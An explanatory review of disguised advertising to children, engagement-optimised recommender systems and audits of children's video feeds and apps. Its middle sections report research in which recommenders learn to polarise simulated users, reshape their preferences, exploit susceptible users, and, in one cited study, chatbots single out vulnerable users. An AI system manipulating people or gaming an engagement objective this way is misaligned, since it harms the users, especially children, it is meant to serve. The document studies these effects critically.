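The UK Advertising Standards Authority's *Consumer awareness and understanding of influencer marketing summary report* draws on research it commissioned into how consumers recognise influencer advertising, mainly on TikTok and Instagram. A summary of the findings by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) lists three features that make paid posts hard to distinguish from genuine recommendations: the lack of advertising breaks, highly personalised algorithms, and influencers' constant recommendations. Personalisation makes each paid post resemble the posts around it, so someone who watches a lot of skincare videos will probably see paid skincare videos among them. The findings concern consumers in general, so the difficulty is not limited to young people.

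The European Union's Digital Services Act bans platforms from using profiles of minors to choose advertisements for them. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Mosnar and colleagues (2026) argue that the ban misses much of the advertising teenagers see, because the Act's definition of an advertisement leaves out influencers' promotions and brands' own promotional posts. They audited TikTok with pairs of simulated accounts. According to *What do children see on TikTok?*, published by their institute, KInIT, one account in each pair belonged to a supposed 16- or 17-year-old and the other to a supposed 20- or 21-year-old. The two matched in gender, location and interests, and ran at the same times for ten days in December 2025.

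The accounts in Briefly's *Undisclosed ads on TikTok skirt ban on profiling minors* watched 7,095 videos, of which 19% contained advertising. In about 56% of those, the promoter had not added the required label. A platform can identify an advertisement bought through its own system, but it has much more trouble identifying a video whose maker hides a private payment, and may recommend that video to a teenager as it would any other.

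The audit used simulated accounts, so it measured what TikTok served but not what real teenagers notice. A teenager may know that TikTok picks videos to suit her interests without realising that some of them are meant to sell her something. Feijoo, Núñez-Gómez and Álvarez-Flores describe a study of young people's attitudes to personalised advertising on Instagram. Many felt overwhelmed by the advertisements, but few were willing to pay for a version without them, and they often put convenience ahead of privacy. Their complaints show that they were aware of some advertising, but not whether they understood how personalisation might influence them or noticed the paid posts that looked like everything else.

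### Whether labels help

The usual remedy is to label the advertisement. A label can protect a child only if she notices it, understands it and responds differently to the advertisement, and many labels fail at one of these steps.

Wording greatly affects how well children understand a disclosure. A Google representative told an FTC workshop that only one child in ten understood the phrase "includes paid promotion". Young children couldn't read it, and older ones struggled with its meaning. Google then tried an icon linked to an animated explanation, with the sentence "This channel got money or free things to make this video". Nine in ten children read the sentence and could explain that a company had given the video-maker something in the hope of selling to them. But the animation may account for much of the improvement, and a child in the middle of a video may never press the icon.

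Even teenagers can benefit from labels that explain an advertisement's purpose. FTC staff cite an experiment in which children aged 12 to 14 were more likely to recognise a sponsored video as advertising, and to understand its persuasive intent, when the label said the sponsor was paying to make them like the product than when it disclosed only the payment.

Timing affects whether children notice a label. In *Effects of disclosing influencer marketing in videos*, Van Reijmersdal, Rozendaal and colleagues (2020) tracked the eye movements of 272 Dutch children aged 10 to 13 as they watched a sponsored video. The children looked more at a label shown before the video than at one shown as it began, and they remembered it better. In an experiment by De Pauw and colleagues, 142 children aged 8 to 10 watched a film excerpt featuring a brand of chocolate. Those who saw a warning beforehand understood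 the product placement better than those who saw it at the bottom of the screen throughout the excerpt.

It is less clear that noticing and understanding a label makes children harder to persuade. In another experiment by De Pauw and colleagues, 98 children of the same ages watched a cooking programme that featured a brand of ketchup. One group first saw a red warning triangle for six seconds, another heard an alarm and a spoken warning, and the third received no warning. The children then answered four questions about whether they had seen a brand, who had put it there and why. They averaged 2.18 out of four with the visual warning, 1.85 with the spoken one and 1.26 with none. Yet the children who saw the visual warning liked the ketchup more than those who had no warning, scoring it 3.97 out of 5 compared with 3.23. The difference was barely statistically significant, so it is weak evidence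 that warnings backfire, but it gives no sign that the visual warning protected the children who saw it.

The Dutch eye-tracking results are more encouraging. Children who understood that the video was sponsored were more critical of the sponsored content, and those who were more critical liked the brand, the video and the influencer less. However, the study randomised only the label and its timing, so these relationships are associations. A child who already disliked the influencer might have found it easier to be critical.

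*Effects of social media sponsorship disclosure on adolescents' advertising literacy* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with 3,149 Taiwanese students aged 15 to 18. They all saw a post about friends sharing an alcohol-free Heineken beer at a birthday party. Without a label, 65% recognised it as an advertisement. Hashtags at the end raised this to 69%, and hashtags plus an opening sentence naming the sponsor raised it to 80%. On a four-point scale, the students' intention to buy the beer averaged 1.96 without a label, 2.00 with hashtags and 1.99 with hashtags and the opening sentence, differences small enough to be chance.

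Even with the fullest label, one student in five did not realise that the post was an advertisement, and the label made no measurable difference to what the students wanted. The result might differ for another product, especially as few of the students were keen on the beer to begin with, but it fits the earlier evidence that people often fail to use what they know about advertising. KInIT's researchers suggest that labels also fall short because teenagers who feel a personal bond with an influencer trust that influencer even when they see the label.

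### Whether lessons help

Unlike a label, a lesson can help children with advertisements that nobody has labelled. De Jans, Hudders and Cauberghe (2017), in *Advertising literacy training*, tested a lesson on advertising with children aged 7 to 8 and 10 to 11. Some saw a product placement straight after the lesson, some saw it a week later, and others had no lesson. The lesson improved children's understanding of the product placement in both age groups, and the improvement was still there a week later.

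Better understanding affected whether children would ask for the product, but only among those who didn't much like advertising in general. This resembles the Dutch finding that a critical attitude matters, and suggests that a lesson may do little for a child who thinks advertisements are fun. A week is also a short time to remember a lesson, and the experiment included no children below seven. For teenagers and adults, Lin and colleagues cite a study in which a lesson combined with a label reduced intention to buy more than a label alone did, so the two remedies may work better together.

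Lessons might also teach children to look for the clues adults use to recognise advertisements. Blades and colleagues suggest this for web pages, where an advertisement's wording or its contrast with the rest of the page can reveal it. Looking for clues would not help with the celebrity's sweater, because the viewer has none to find.

### Who has to do the work

Labels and lessons both rely on the child to resist advertising herself. A five-year-old would have to interrupt a video she is enjoying, read or listen to a warning, work out what it means and then resist wanting the advertised toy. A rule that relies on labels therefore depends on the abilities she has least of.

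The FTC staff largely accept this objection. Jennifer Harris, a speaker at their workshop, estimated that a teenager who saw 1,200 advertising messages daily and spent five seconds resisting each one would spend almost two hours a day on it. The staff also reject leaving the job to parents, who can't watch a small screen all day and often miss disguised advertising themselves. They place the main responsibility on advertisers, who know about the payment and design the promotion.

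The staff mainly recommend that companies not disguise advertising to children at all, and that they separate it from the entertainment, for example with a blank screen, a change of music or a different presenter. The staff also suggest announcements like those on television, but the older research found that these generally didn't help young children, so the visual break may matter more than the words.

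For companies that continue to mix advertising with other content, FTC staff recommend spoken and written labels each time a product appears, in plain words that explain the sponsor's purpose. They also recommend a standard icon, more education, and platform rules requiring video-makers to declare payments. In announcing the paper, the FTC warned that labels are unlikely to work for younger children. The staff acknowledge that research on digital advertising is still developing and does not support definitive conclusions. The research also largely leaves out neurodivergent children, who may learn to recognise advertising at different ages.

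Industry groups told the workshop that advertising pays for free children's content, and that restrictions could reduce the quality of that content or push families towards subscriptions. They also argued that parents control most purchases. These are reasonable points about cost and financial harm, but an advertisement can still make a child want a toy that a parent refuses to buy.

The campaign group Fairplay (2023) called the FTC staff paper a major shift for the agency. The Toy Association's *FTC Releases Staff Recommendations on 'Stealth Advertising'* (2023) stressed that the paper contained only recommendations and created no new policy. The staff warned, however, that companies could still be liable under the existing ban on unfair or deceptive practices. They also want platforms to let parents block videos that contain advertising. This works only if video-makers declare their payments,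 and the TikTok audit found that many don't.

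## How an engagement objective comes to reward exploitation

Platforms often can't tell that a video is a paid promotion, but they record how long each person watches it. If a disguised advertisement keeps a child watching longer than a story would, an engagement objective gives the advertisement the higher score.

### The ranking score

Recommender systems rank items by a score. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) expresses this score as s(u, i, c), the predicted value of showing item i to user u in context c, such as the time of day or device type. Few users rate what they see, so the predictions are usually based on behaviour such as clicks, purchases and viewing time. Short-video services typically combine expected watch time, the proportion of the video watched, and likes, comments and shares, according to *The Layout Is the Model* (2025).

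The social network X, formerly Twitter, publishes its ranking code. X (2026) gives the score of a post as a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(action₁) + w₂ × P(action₂) + …

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will take a certain action, such as liking, replying to, sharing or reporting the post. Each w is a weight that the company sets, positive for likes and shares and negative for blocks, mutes and reports.

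X added its working weights to the public code in August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, 0.004 for each second of viewing, and −234 for a report. The report weight is so large because reports are rare, and the probability it multiplies is therefore usually tiny. X keeps adjusting the weights. According to Mick's thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by December a like counted for 0.708, and the penalty for a predicted "not interested" click had grown from 43.2 in August to 55.72.

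Suppose the model predicts that a user has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying and a one in 10,000 chance of reporting it, and will look at it for 30 seconds. With the August weights, the predicted like and reply each add 0.05, the predicted report subtracts 0.023 and the predicted viewing time adds 0.12, for a total of about 0.20. Viewing time contributes the most, although the user only has to look. For someone who would never report anything, the same post scores 0.22.

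X then adjusts the total, for instance by lowering the scores of repeated posts from one author. X isn't a service for young children, and a children's app may use quite different weights, but outsiders can rarely check them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* described an earlier Twitter release as the first time a major social media platform had published its engagement formula.

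### One turn of the cycle

The predictions come from a cycle in which the software shows something, records the response, and learns from the record before showing something else. The five-year-old with the unboxing video might go through it like this:

1. **Show.** The app has little data about her, so it offers a mixture that includes a counting cartoon and an unboxing video.
2. **Record.** She leaves the cartoon halfway through and watches the unboxing video to the end. The app stores what it offered, what she opened and how long she stayed.
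3. **Retrain.** The operator updates the model with her records and everyone else's, so that its predictions come closer to what people did. The model now predicts longer viewing when it pairs unboxing videos with histories like hers.
4. **Show again.** Unboxing videos score higher for her than before, so the app offers her more of them, and the cycle repeats.

She can respond only to what the app offers. After several rounds of recommendations, cartoons may hardly appear in her feed, so the app collects little new evidence about whether she would enjoy them. De Pasquale and colleagues call this exposure bias, in which a missing click may mean that the user never saw the item, not that she wasn't interested. They add that even small distortions in the data can compound, because each round shapes the data for the next.

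### Why unrecognised persuasion looks like satisfaction

The record in step 2 contains what the child did but not why. Platforms usually infer the reason by assuming that people choose what they want, which economists call revealed preference. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform that does this to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips without knowing whether the guest loved them or hopes someone will take the bowl away.

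Platforms give users ways to object to posts. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* explains that users can hide a post, which helps to limit similar ones, or report it. Pressing "Show less" temporarily lowers the ranking score of that post and others like it. But users have to decide that a post is unwelcome before they use any of these controls.

Users who don't recognise persuasion probably send these signals rarely. A child who thinks an unboxing video is a show has no reason to report it as an advertisement, and may not be able to read the menu. This is an inference from how the controls work, and it has exceptions, since a bored child will stop watching and a parent may block the channel.

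Williams and colleagues offer some indirect support for this. They say users' ratings of chatbots can mislead because people give them before any harm appears and don't see everything the chatbot did.

Correcting a feed's recommendations is hard even for adults who know what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models users whose habits conflict with their goals, such as someone who needs calm music for work but uses a service that earns more the longer she listens. In a simple case, suppose there are two kinds of item, and the tempting kind holds her attention twice as long as the useful kind. Even if she always accepts the useful kind, she has to turn down the tempting kind more than half the time before the software stops favouring it. This is harder when other users' tastes have shaped the software's default recommendations. A young child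 is unlikely to plan refusals this way.

### A thousand users

The score can favour a disguised advertisement that most users dislike. In an invented example, a service has 1,000 users, of whom 20 are susceptible. It can offer each user either a plain cartoon (A) or a disguised advertisement (B). A holds everyone for 10 minutes. B holds the susceptible users for 16 minutes and the others for 6.

If the operator has to pick one item for everybody, A is the better choice because it averages 10 minutes, while B averages (20 × 16 + 980 × 6) ÷ 1,000 = 6.2. The operator may never have thought about the 20 susceptible users, but they are protected because B bores the other 980.

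Personalisation removes that protection because the software can now give B to the 20 susceptible users and A to everyone else. This raises the average to (20 × 16 + 980 × 10) ÷ 1,000 = 10.12 minutes. Suppose A is worth +5 to a susceptible user, who enjoys it and perhaps learns something, and B is worth −5.

| Choice | Average minutes, all users | Minutes per susceptible user | Value to each susceptible user |
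|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 10 | 10 | +5 |
| B for everyone | 6.2 | 16 | −5 |
| B for the 20, A for the rest | 10.12 | 16 | −5 |

The operator sees average viewing rise by 1.2%, but the engagement figures don't show that each susceptible user is 10 points worse off, a total loss of 200 points. Measuring value directly would be of limited help if the operator looked only at the average. If A is also worth +5 to the other 980 users, they lose nothing, while the 20 susceptible users go from a benefit of 5 to a harm of 5. The average falls only from 5 to 4.8, which looks like a slight decline for everyone.

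The software can give B to users without establishing that they are susceptible. If a user has probability s of being susceptible, B will hold that user for 16s + 6(1 − s) minutes on average, which is more than 10 whenever s is above 0.4. Suppose 40 users share a viewing history and only half of them are susceptible. B will average 11 minutes across the group, so the software will give B to all 40, including the 20 who find it dull.

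The same threshold applies to a whole service. If 60% of its users are susceptible, as might be the case on an app for small children, B averages 12 minutes across all users and beats A even without personalisation. Limiting what an operator may learn about individual users would therefore protect a child better on a general video site than on an app made for preschoolers, where the operator already knows roughly who is watching.

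B meets both conditions for exploitation, since the extra minutes depend on users not recognising the advertisement and the result is bad for them. If B kept susceptible users for only 9 minutes, an engagement objective would never favour it, however harmful it was. A penalty or constraint on the objective could also change the choice. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, chatbots found the vulnerable users when they made up 2% of the total, but the arithmetic here doesn't show that real software can find such a small group.

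### When people choose what they don't want

The operator in this example might not care about the users, but Kleinberg and colleagues show that a similar problem arises for a platform that wants to make its users happy but can observe only their behaviour. They attribute the problem to inconsistent preferences, meaning that what someone does in the moment can differ from what she wants on reflection.

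In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user scrolls through a stream of items. Her reflective side gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. She could spend the same time on something else worth W. With probability p, an item triggers her impulsive side, and she moves on to the next item without thinking. They call p the "moreishness" of the content.

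A session therefore has two parts. While her reflective side wants more, she sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that she gets nothing from the content, but impulse carries her through another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs her W. Adding the parts together gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

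Raising p makes the session longer and the user worse off. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, the formulas give these results:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only p, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a net value of zero. Past that setting she quits, so the platform would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse, with no warning in the session data.

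A platform also can't tell good content from moreish content by session length. Suppose the platform had instead made its content interesting for longer, with q = 0.8 and p = 0. Sessions would again average 5 items, but the user's net value would be 10 instead of 1.

The model describes someone who knows what is good for her but can't always act on it, which is closer to a failure to resist than a failure to notice. It also assumes she can accurately estimate what a visit is worth to her, which limits the harm because she stays away once a visit would do her more harm than good. A young child may not be able to make that estimate. If the user in the table kept coming back regardless, a p of 0.9 would give sessions of 11 items and a net value of −5. Kleinberg and colleagues don't model such a user, but their formulas suggest she would be both the most engaged person on the platform and the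 worst off.

### When engagement does track value

People mostly watch what they like, so engagement is often a reasonable guide to what they value. A child who watches a good cartoon to the end gives the operator accurate information about its value. In the model, when p is zero and the platform improves its content, sessions get longer because users get more out of them. Moreish content can also be valuable, since content that appeals to impulse may be more enjoyable too, in which case engagement and value rise together up to a point.

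Kleinberg and colleagues give two conditions under which maximising engagement is nearly the best thing a platform can do for its users: nothing on offer is very moreish, and all of it has roughly the same value per item. They also put a limit on the loss. If p is never above α, and v is always within β of some typical value v₀, the user loses at most

2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

compared with the best content available, where T is the average session length with that best content. If α is 0.05, β is 0.1, v₀ is 3 and T is 2, the most she can lose is about 0.56, when the best content would give her around 4.

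In the model, the most engaging content can differ from the best content for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may keep people interested for longer while giving them less per item. An example of the second is a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough.

A platform can look for these problems by asking users whether they were glad they spent the time, and checking whether longer sessions go with more positive answers. But surveys produce far less data than ordinary use. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports on a workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. The participants thought signals other than engagement could improve results for both platforms and society, but the quantity and quality of the data made them hard to use at scale.

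Even if engagement tracks value for users in general, it may not do so for some of them. Kleinberg and colleagues note that some people can't stop eating nuts and others have no trouble stopping. In the 1,000-user example, 980 people spend longer with the item they presumably prefer, so a survey of everyone would probably find that engagement tracks value well. The other 20 spend longer with the item that is worse for them. Engagement is a safe guide for susceptible users only if the items they spend longest with are also good for them, which an operator can't establish by averaging over everyone else.

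### Changing the users

In all these cases the software exploits a weakness users already have. It could also raise engagement by giving users tastes that are easier to satisfy or by replacing them with other people.

Exploiting an existing weakness and creating a new one usually need different kinds of optimisation. Short-horizon optimisation chooses whatever should get the best response now, which is enough to give item B to the 20 susceptible users. Creating a weakness often means showing people something they don't yet want in order to get a better response later. Training rewards this only if it counts those later responses, as long-horizon optimisation does. Long-horizon optimisation usually uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps.

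Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender that has to predict clicks can improve either by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable. It might make them more predictable by changing existing users' interests or by driving some users away. For example, inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones, and this would count as an improvement in the recommender's performance.

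In the 1,000-user example, if the operator regularly showed B to everyone, the people it bored might leave. The susceptible share of the remaining users would then rise, perhaps past the 0.4 at which B becomes the best choice to show everyone.

Short-horizon training is supposed to stop software from learning to take such opportunities, because it doesn't reward their later benefits. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which a learner that cooperated lost half a point immediately and gained a full point in the next round. Learners trained only on the current round's score almost never cooperated. The researchers then added an outer loop that repeatedly replaced the worst-scoring fifth of a group of learners with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large groups, the learners now often cooperated, even though each one's own training rule still counted only the current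 round.

The researchers also built a toy news recommender in which seeing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. With the outer loop, the software took less time to learn to predict clicks, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. The researchers designed the simulation to allow these changes, so it shows only that the choice of training method can amplify them. The amplification appeared only in learners that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that more capable systems may be more prone to it.

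Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied software designed to plan for the long term. They call it user tampering when a recommender manipulates people's opinions to increase their long-term engagement. To test for it formally, they compare what the software learned to recommend with what it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences, and they count any difference as tampering. Giving B to the 20 susceptible users would not count, because B keeps them engaged longer even if their preferences never change.

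Their simulation made 30 recommendations in a row to one of five invented users, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source. Seeing the opposing side's articles made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's, an effect loosely based on research into social media. After training, the software followed a pattern with left-wing users:

- for roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles, and the responses revealed the user's leanings
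- in the second quarter, it mainly showed right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on but which made them more partisan
- in the second half, it mainly showed left-wing articles and collected the extra clicks

It did the reverse with right-wing users and left the centrist alone, because the centrist's preferences couldn't be shifted in this way. The pattern also appeared with users not seen in training. A much simpler strategy, which tried sources at random for a third of the session and then kept to the most successful, earned similar rewards. The software therefore gained little by polarising people, yet repeated training runs produced the same behaviour. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their simulation is far simpler than a commercial service, and they chose a world in which polarising people would work.

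Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured what users might lose. Engagement figures don't account for changes in preferences, so a recommender that completely replaced someone's tastes would look successful as long as that person stayed engaged. Their simulated users could drift towards tastes that made them easier to predict and therefore easier to serve. Long-horizon training produced a total engagement score of 7.49, compared with 5.71 for short-horizon training.

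Carroll and colleagues then scored the same choices by the preferences users had at the start. The short-horizon recommender got 1.99 and the long-horizon one got −0.08, so what users ended up choosing under the long-horizon recommender would have been worth nothing to them at the start. Scored by the preferences users would have developed if they had seen random recommendations, the two got 2.01 and −1.09. The long-horizon recommender was more engaging largely because it had changed what people liked. The short-horizon recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less, so a short horizon reduces this problem without removing it.

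These results again come from a simulation designed so that manipulation would be rewarded. It isn't clear how many commercial services work this way. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote that large platforms such as Facebook had begun to adopt reinforcement learning, but in 2026 De Pasquale and colleagues described it as largely experimental in recommender systems and not yet widely used. For young children, the more immediate concern is probably that even ordinary ranking can exploit weaknesses they already have.

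A company can optimise over a long horizon even when its software doesn't. If it runs two versions of an app for several months and keeps the one that more people return to, it selects for slow effects on users, much as the outer loop did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. It is unknown whether this has made real users easier to exploit. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

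## Video feeds and games that children use

Outsiders cannot watch a company's recommender learn, so researchers study real products indirectly. Some audit a feed by running test accounts and recording what it serves them. Others play children's apps and list the tactics they find. Lawsuits and journalists have also uncovered internal documents about which metrics companies wanted to raise. Audits don't show why a feed served something, and a document can show a company's goal without showing what its software learned from pursuing it. To show that a system learned to target children, researchers would have to connect these two kinds of evidence, and they have not had the data to do that.

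### Where a child's search leads

A thumbnail, the small still image that represents a video in a list, works as an advertisement for that video. Radesky, Bridgewater and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Content Recommendations on a Video-Sharing Platform Used by Children*, examined the thumbnails that YouTube recommends after searches popular with children aged 6 to 11. They entered 12 search terms, including "Minecraft", "Roblox" and "MrBeast", on a new computer without logging in. For each term, a researcher opened the first unsponsored video, saved the 12 recommendations that appeared at its end, clicked on one at random, and repeated the process until they had saved 20 screens of recommendations. Trained students then coded the 2,880 thumbnails for six features.

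| Feature of the thumbnail | Present at least mildly | Clearly present |
|---|---|---|
| Drama and intrigue | 91.5% | 35.8% |
| Visual loudness, such as glaring colours and huge text | 79.1% | 32.2% |
| Lavish excess, such as piles of money or toys | 44.7% | 14.8% |
| Creepy, bizarre or disturbing images | 44.6% | 15.3% |
| Violence, peril or pranks | 40.6% | 9.7% |
| Gender stereotypes, including sexualised bodies | 18.2% | 4.8% |

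Two in five thumbnails contained some violence or danger, but it was obvious in only one in ten.

The recommendations mostly didn't get worse with each click, although Radesky and colleagues had expected them to. Visual loudness rose slightly over the 20 screens, gender stereotypes became less common, and the other features showed no clear trend. Random clicking may explain this, since a child who likes horror would keep choosing it. The study also didn't include adults' searches for comparison, so it isn't evidence that children get worse recommendations than anyone else.

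Some platforms let creators publish a video with two thumbnails and keep the one that attracts more engagement. If most of a channel's viewers are children, its owner will end up with the one that appeals more to children, even if the recommender has no data on who is watching.

With toddlers, the main worry has been videos with innocent thumbnails that show characters such as Peppa Pig or Elsa in violent or sexual scenes. In *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on 4,797 hand-labelled videos, and it distinguished appropriate from inappropriate ones with 84.3% accuracy. For each search term, they then ran 100 simulations of a toddler who picks one of the top ten results at random and follows random recommendations for ten steps.

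The simulated toddler met at least one inappropriate video in 3.5% of these walks. Other researchers often repeat this figure, but it comes from search terms taken from a forum about disturbing videos, with the offensive words removed. With other child-related terms, such as "learn colors for kids", the figure was 1.3%. Most of the inappropriate videos appeared near the start of a walk, so this audit doesn't show recommendations leading toddlers steadily towards worse material either.

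Both percentages may be much too low. Papadamou and colleagues checked 300 of the 176,619 videos that the classifier had passed as appropriate and found that five (1.6%) were disturbing. At that rate, the classifier would have missed about 2,800 disturbing videos, compared with the 338 it flagged, though the sample is small. The audit covered only the main YouTube site, not YouTube Kids.

YouTube's software could have recommended disturbing videos to toddlers without choosing the videos because they were disturbing. Yesilada and Lewandowsky's *Systematic review* (2022) found four studies of recommendations unsafe for children, with mixed results. One, by Stöcker and Preuss, called such recommendations collateral damage from a system designed for other goals. The uploaders copied the titles and tags of popular cartoons, and a recommender that relies on such similarities will tend to show their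 videos beside the originals.

Studies of what children actually watched don't rely on artificial clicking. *YouTube Viewing and Content Quality in Toddlers* describes a 2025 analysis by Bonus and colleagues in which only a third of the videos had any educational content, and three-quarters of the children had watched at least one video with problematic content. But these figures don't separate what the feed suggested from what a child or parent searched for.

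### Whether feeds react to children

Many children give a false age when they open an account. In *#BigTech @Minors*, Hilbert, Cingel and colleagues (2025) tested whether feeds respond to such users anyway. They created 396 profiles on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok in 2023, according to *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025), which reuses data from the experiment. Some profiles behaved like eight-year-olds, some like 16-year-olds, and some like 16-year-olds struggling with their mental health.

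The feeds adjusted after a single session. Accounts that behaved like eight-year-olds received almost seven times as much child-directed content as those that behaved like 16-year-olds. The struggling teenagers' accounts received over 70% more distressing content than those of other teenagers. Hilbert and colleagues conclude that platforms know enough about their young users to act on it. But a recommender can produce this result without estimating anyone's age, by giving people more of what they have watched.

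In 2025, YouTube announced that it would use an AI model to estimate the ages of users in the United States, regardless of the birthday they had given, and apply its protections for minors based on those estimates. *YouTube turns to AI to spot children posing as adults* (The Jakarta Post, 2025) reports that YouTube had already done this in other countries for some time. A company could use such estimates to protect children or to hold their attention.

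Whether a child clicks on recommendations can also make a large difference to what she sees. The Star's *YouTube's recommendations send violent and graphic gun videos to 9-year-olds, study finds* (2023) describes a test with two accounts simulating nine-year-old boys who liked video games. Over a month, the account that clicked on YouTube's recommendations received 382 videos about guns, while the one that ignored them received 34. The test compared only one pair of accounts, but the result is what we would expect from a system optimised for engagement.

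Campaigners have run similar tests for older children. In December 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Harm published a test of TikTok using accounts registered to 13-year-old boys, which paused on and liked videos about appearance and muscle building. The group says in *Protect Kids from Online Harm* that by the second hour, one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's rules. The test covered six accounts and 6,781 posts, according to Faisal's report for Paktechstan (2026). The group was campaigning for new laws and judged for itself which posts broke the rules.

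Feeds can also improve. MLex's *YouTube has fewer eating disorder recommendations after regulation, group says* (2026) reports on the same group's tests of YouTube using accounts that simulated 13-year-old girls. Harmful eating-disorder videos fell from one in three recommendations in 2024 to one in nine in 2026. YouTube replied that users' safety was its top priority.

*Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher, Gajula and colleagues, 2026) compared accounts registered to 13- and 18-year-olds on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, using 3,000 videos in all. The younger accounts were shown more harmful material, the opposite of what age filtering should produce. On YouTube, 15% of the videos recommended to them during passive scrolling were harmful, compared with 8.17% for the older accounts.

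Most of the harmful content was low in severity, a category that included comedians joking about sensitive subjects. The study used only 20 accounts, and the child accounts on YouTube had the least restrictive parental settings, according to a preprint of the study (Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues, 2025). The result casts doubt on YouTube's filtering for teenagers with little supervision, but it doesn't explain why the younger accounts fared worse.

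The TikTok audit by Solarova and colleagues comes closer to commercial persuasion, because it measured how closely advertising followed each account's interests. They took the share of an account's advertisements that matched its interest, and subtracted the share on that topic seen by accounts of the same age with other interests. For influencers' and brands' own promotional posts, labelled or not, the gap in percentage points was:

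| Interest | Account aged 16 or 17 | Account aged 20 or 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 86 | 60 |
| Fitness | 84 | 67 |
| Gaming | 93 | 87 |

Solarova and colleagues emphasise that this matching was five to eight times stronger for minors than for adults. However, they compare promotional posts shown to minors with advertisements bought through TikTok's own system and shown to adults, which followed interests much less closely. The difference is far smaller when the same kind of post is compared at both ages, as in the table. Advertising overall made up 5% to 6% of the videos shown to the teenage accounts interested in fitness and gaming, compared with about 23% for the adult ones. Because each cell contains only one account, the safest conclusion is that TikTok matches promotional posts to users' interests at both ages.

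A simulated user, such as a program that clicks at random or likes every fitness video, can't mistake an advertisement for a story, so the feed has no such mistake to learn from. An audit might still detect something the feed had learned from real children, if the feed treated the account as a child's. But the auditors would need the company's records to tell whether the feed had learned that disguised advertisements hold children's attention longer or was only responding to their interest in toys.

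Companies also offer separate services for children, but these protect only the children who use them. TikTok has a restricted mode for American users under 13 that doesn't let them search, comment or message. In *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids*, Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2025) collected 485 different videos from this mode and judged that 83% were not aimed at children. Only nine were inappropriate, so the mode was mostly safe but probably dull for a child. They point out that this gives children a reason to lie about their age and move to the ordinary app.

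### Pressure inside young children's apps

Advertising is almost universal in apps for the youngest children. Meyer, Adkins and colleagues (2019), in *Advertising in Young Children's Apps*, examined 135 apps: 39 that children under six had played in a pilot study, and 96 of the most downloaded apps for children aged five and under. They found at least one type of advertising in 95% of them. They defined advertising broadly, to include familiar commercial characters and teasers for a fuller version of the app. Only 7% of the apps had advertisements hidden behind misleading symbols or disguised as objects in the game.

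Radesky, Hiniker and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence and Characteristics of Manipulative Design in Mobile Applications Used by Children*, studied 160 American children aged three to five who had their own phone or tablet. They used data from the devices to identify up to three apps that each child used most. Adult coders then played each of the resulting 133 apps for 10 to 15 minutes and recorded its manipulative design features.

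| Type of pressure | Apps using it to prolong play | Apps using it to sell | Children with such an app (either purpose: see text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure from a character | 24.8% | 18.8% | 70.6% / 66.3% |
| Time pressure | 17.3% | 10.5% | 63.8% / 20.0% |
| Blocked or hidden exits | 45.9% | 36.8% | 90.6% / 39.4% |
| Lures | 45.1% | 45.9% | 93.1% / 43.1% |

In the last column, the first figure is for prolonging play and the second is for selling. The children's figures are often much higher than the apps' figures because many children used the same few popular apps.

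In *My Talking Tom 2*, a cartoon cat asks "Do you want to give up?" when a player declines the next level. On the shop page of *Kick the Buddy*, the main character tells players to buy something. An adult recognises these as lines the developer wrote, but a four-year-old who thinks of the character as a friend may feel that she is letting him down. She is also unlikely to ask who gains if she carries on.

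Some apps hurry children with deadlines. In *Miraculous*, a character calls out "Save me!" with four seconds left. Other apps announce that an offer is about to end. Children are less likely than adults to realise that the developer invented these deadlines. Hurrying also makes it harder for anyone to think, and preschoolers need longer than most people to consider a choice.

Apps display lures, such as sparkling buttons, trophies or free gifts, just as the player is choosing what to do next. These exploit children's inhibitory control, which is still very immature at this age. A child may press the button even though she knows she was about to stop playing.

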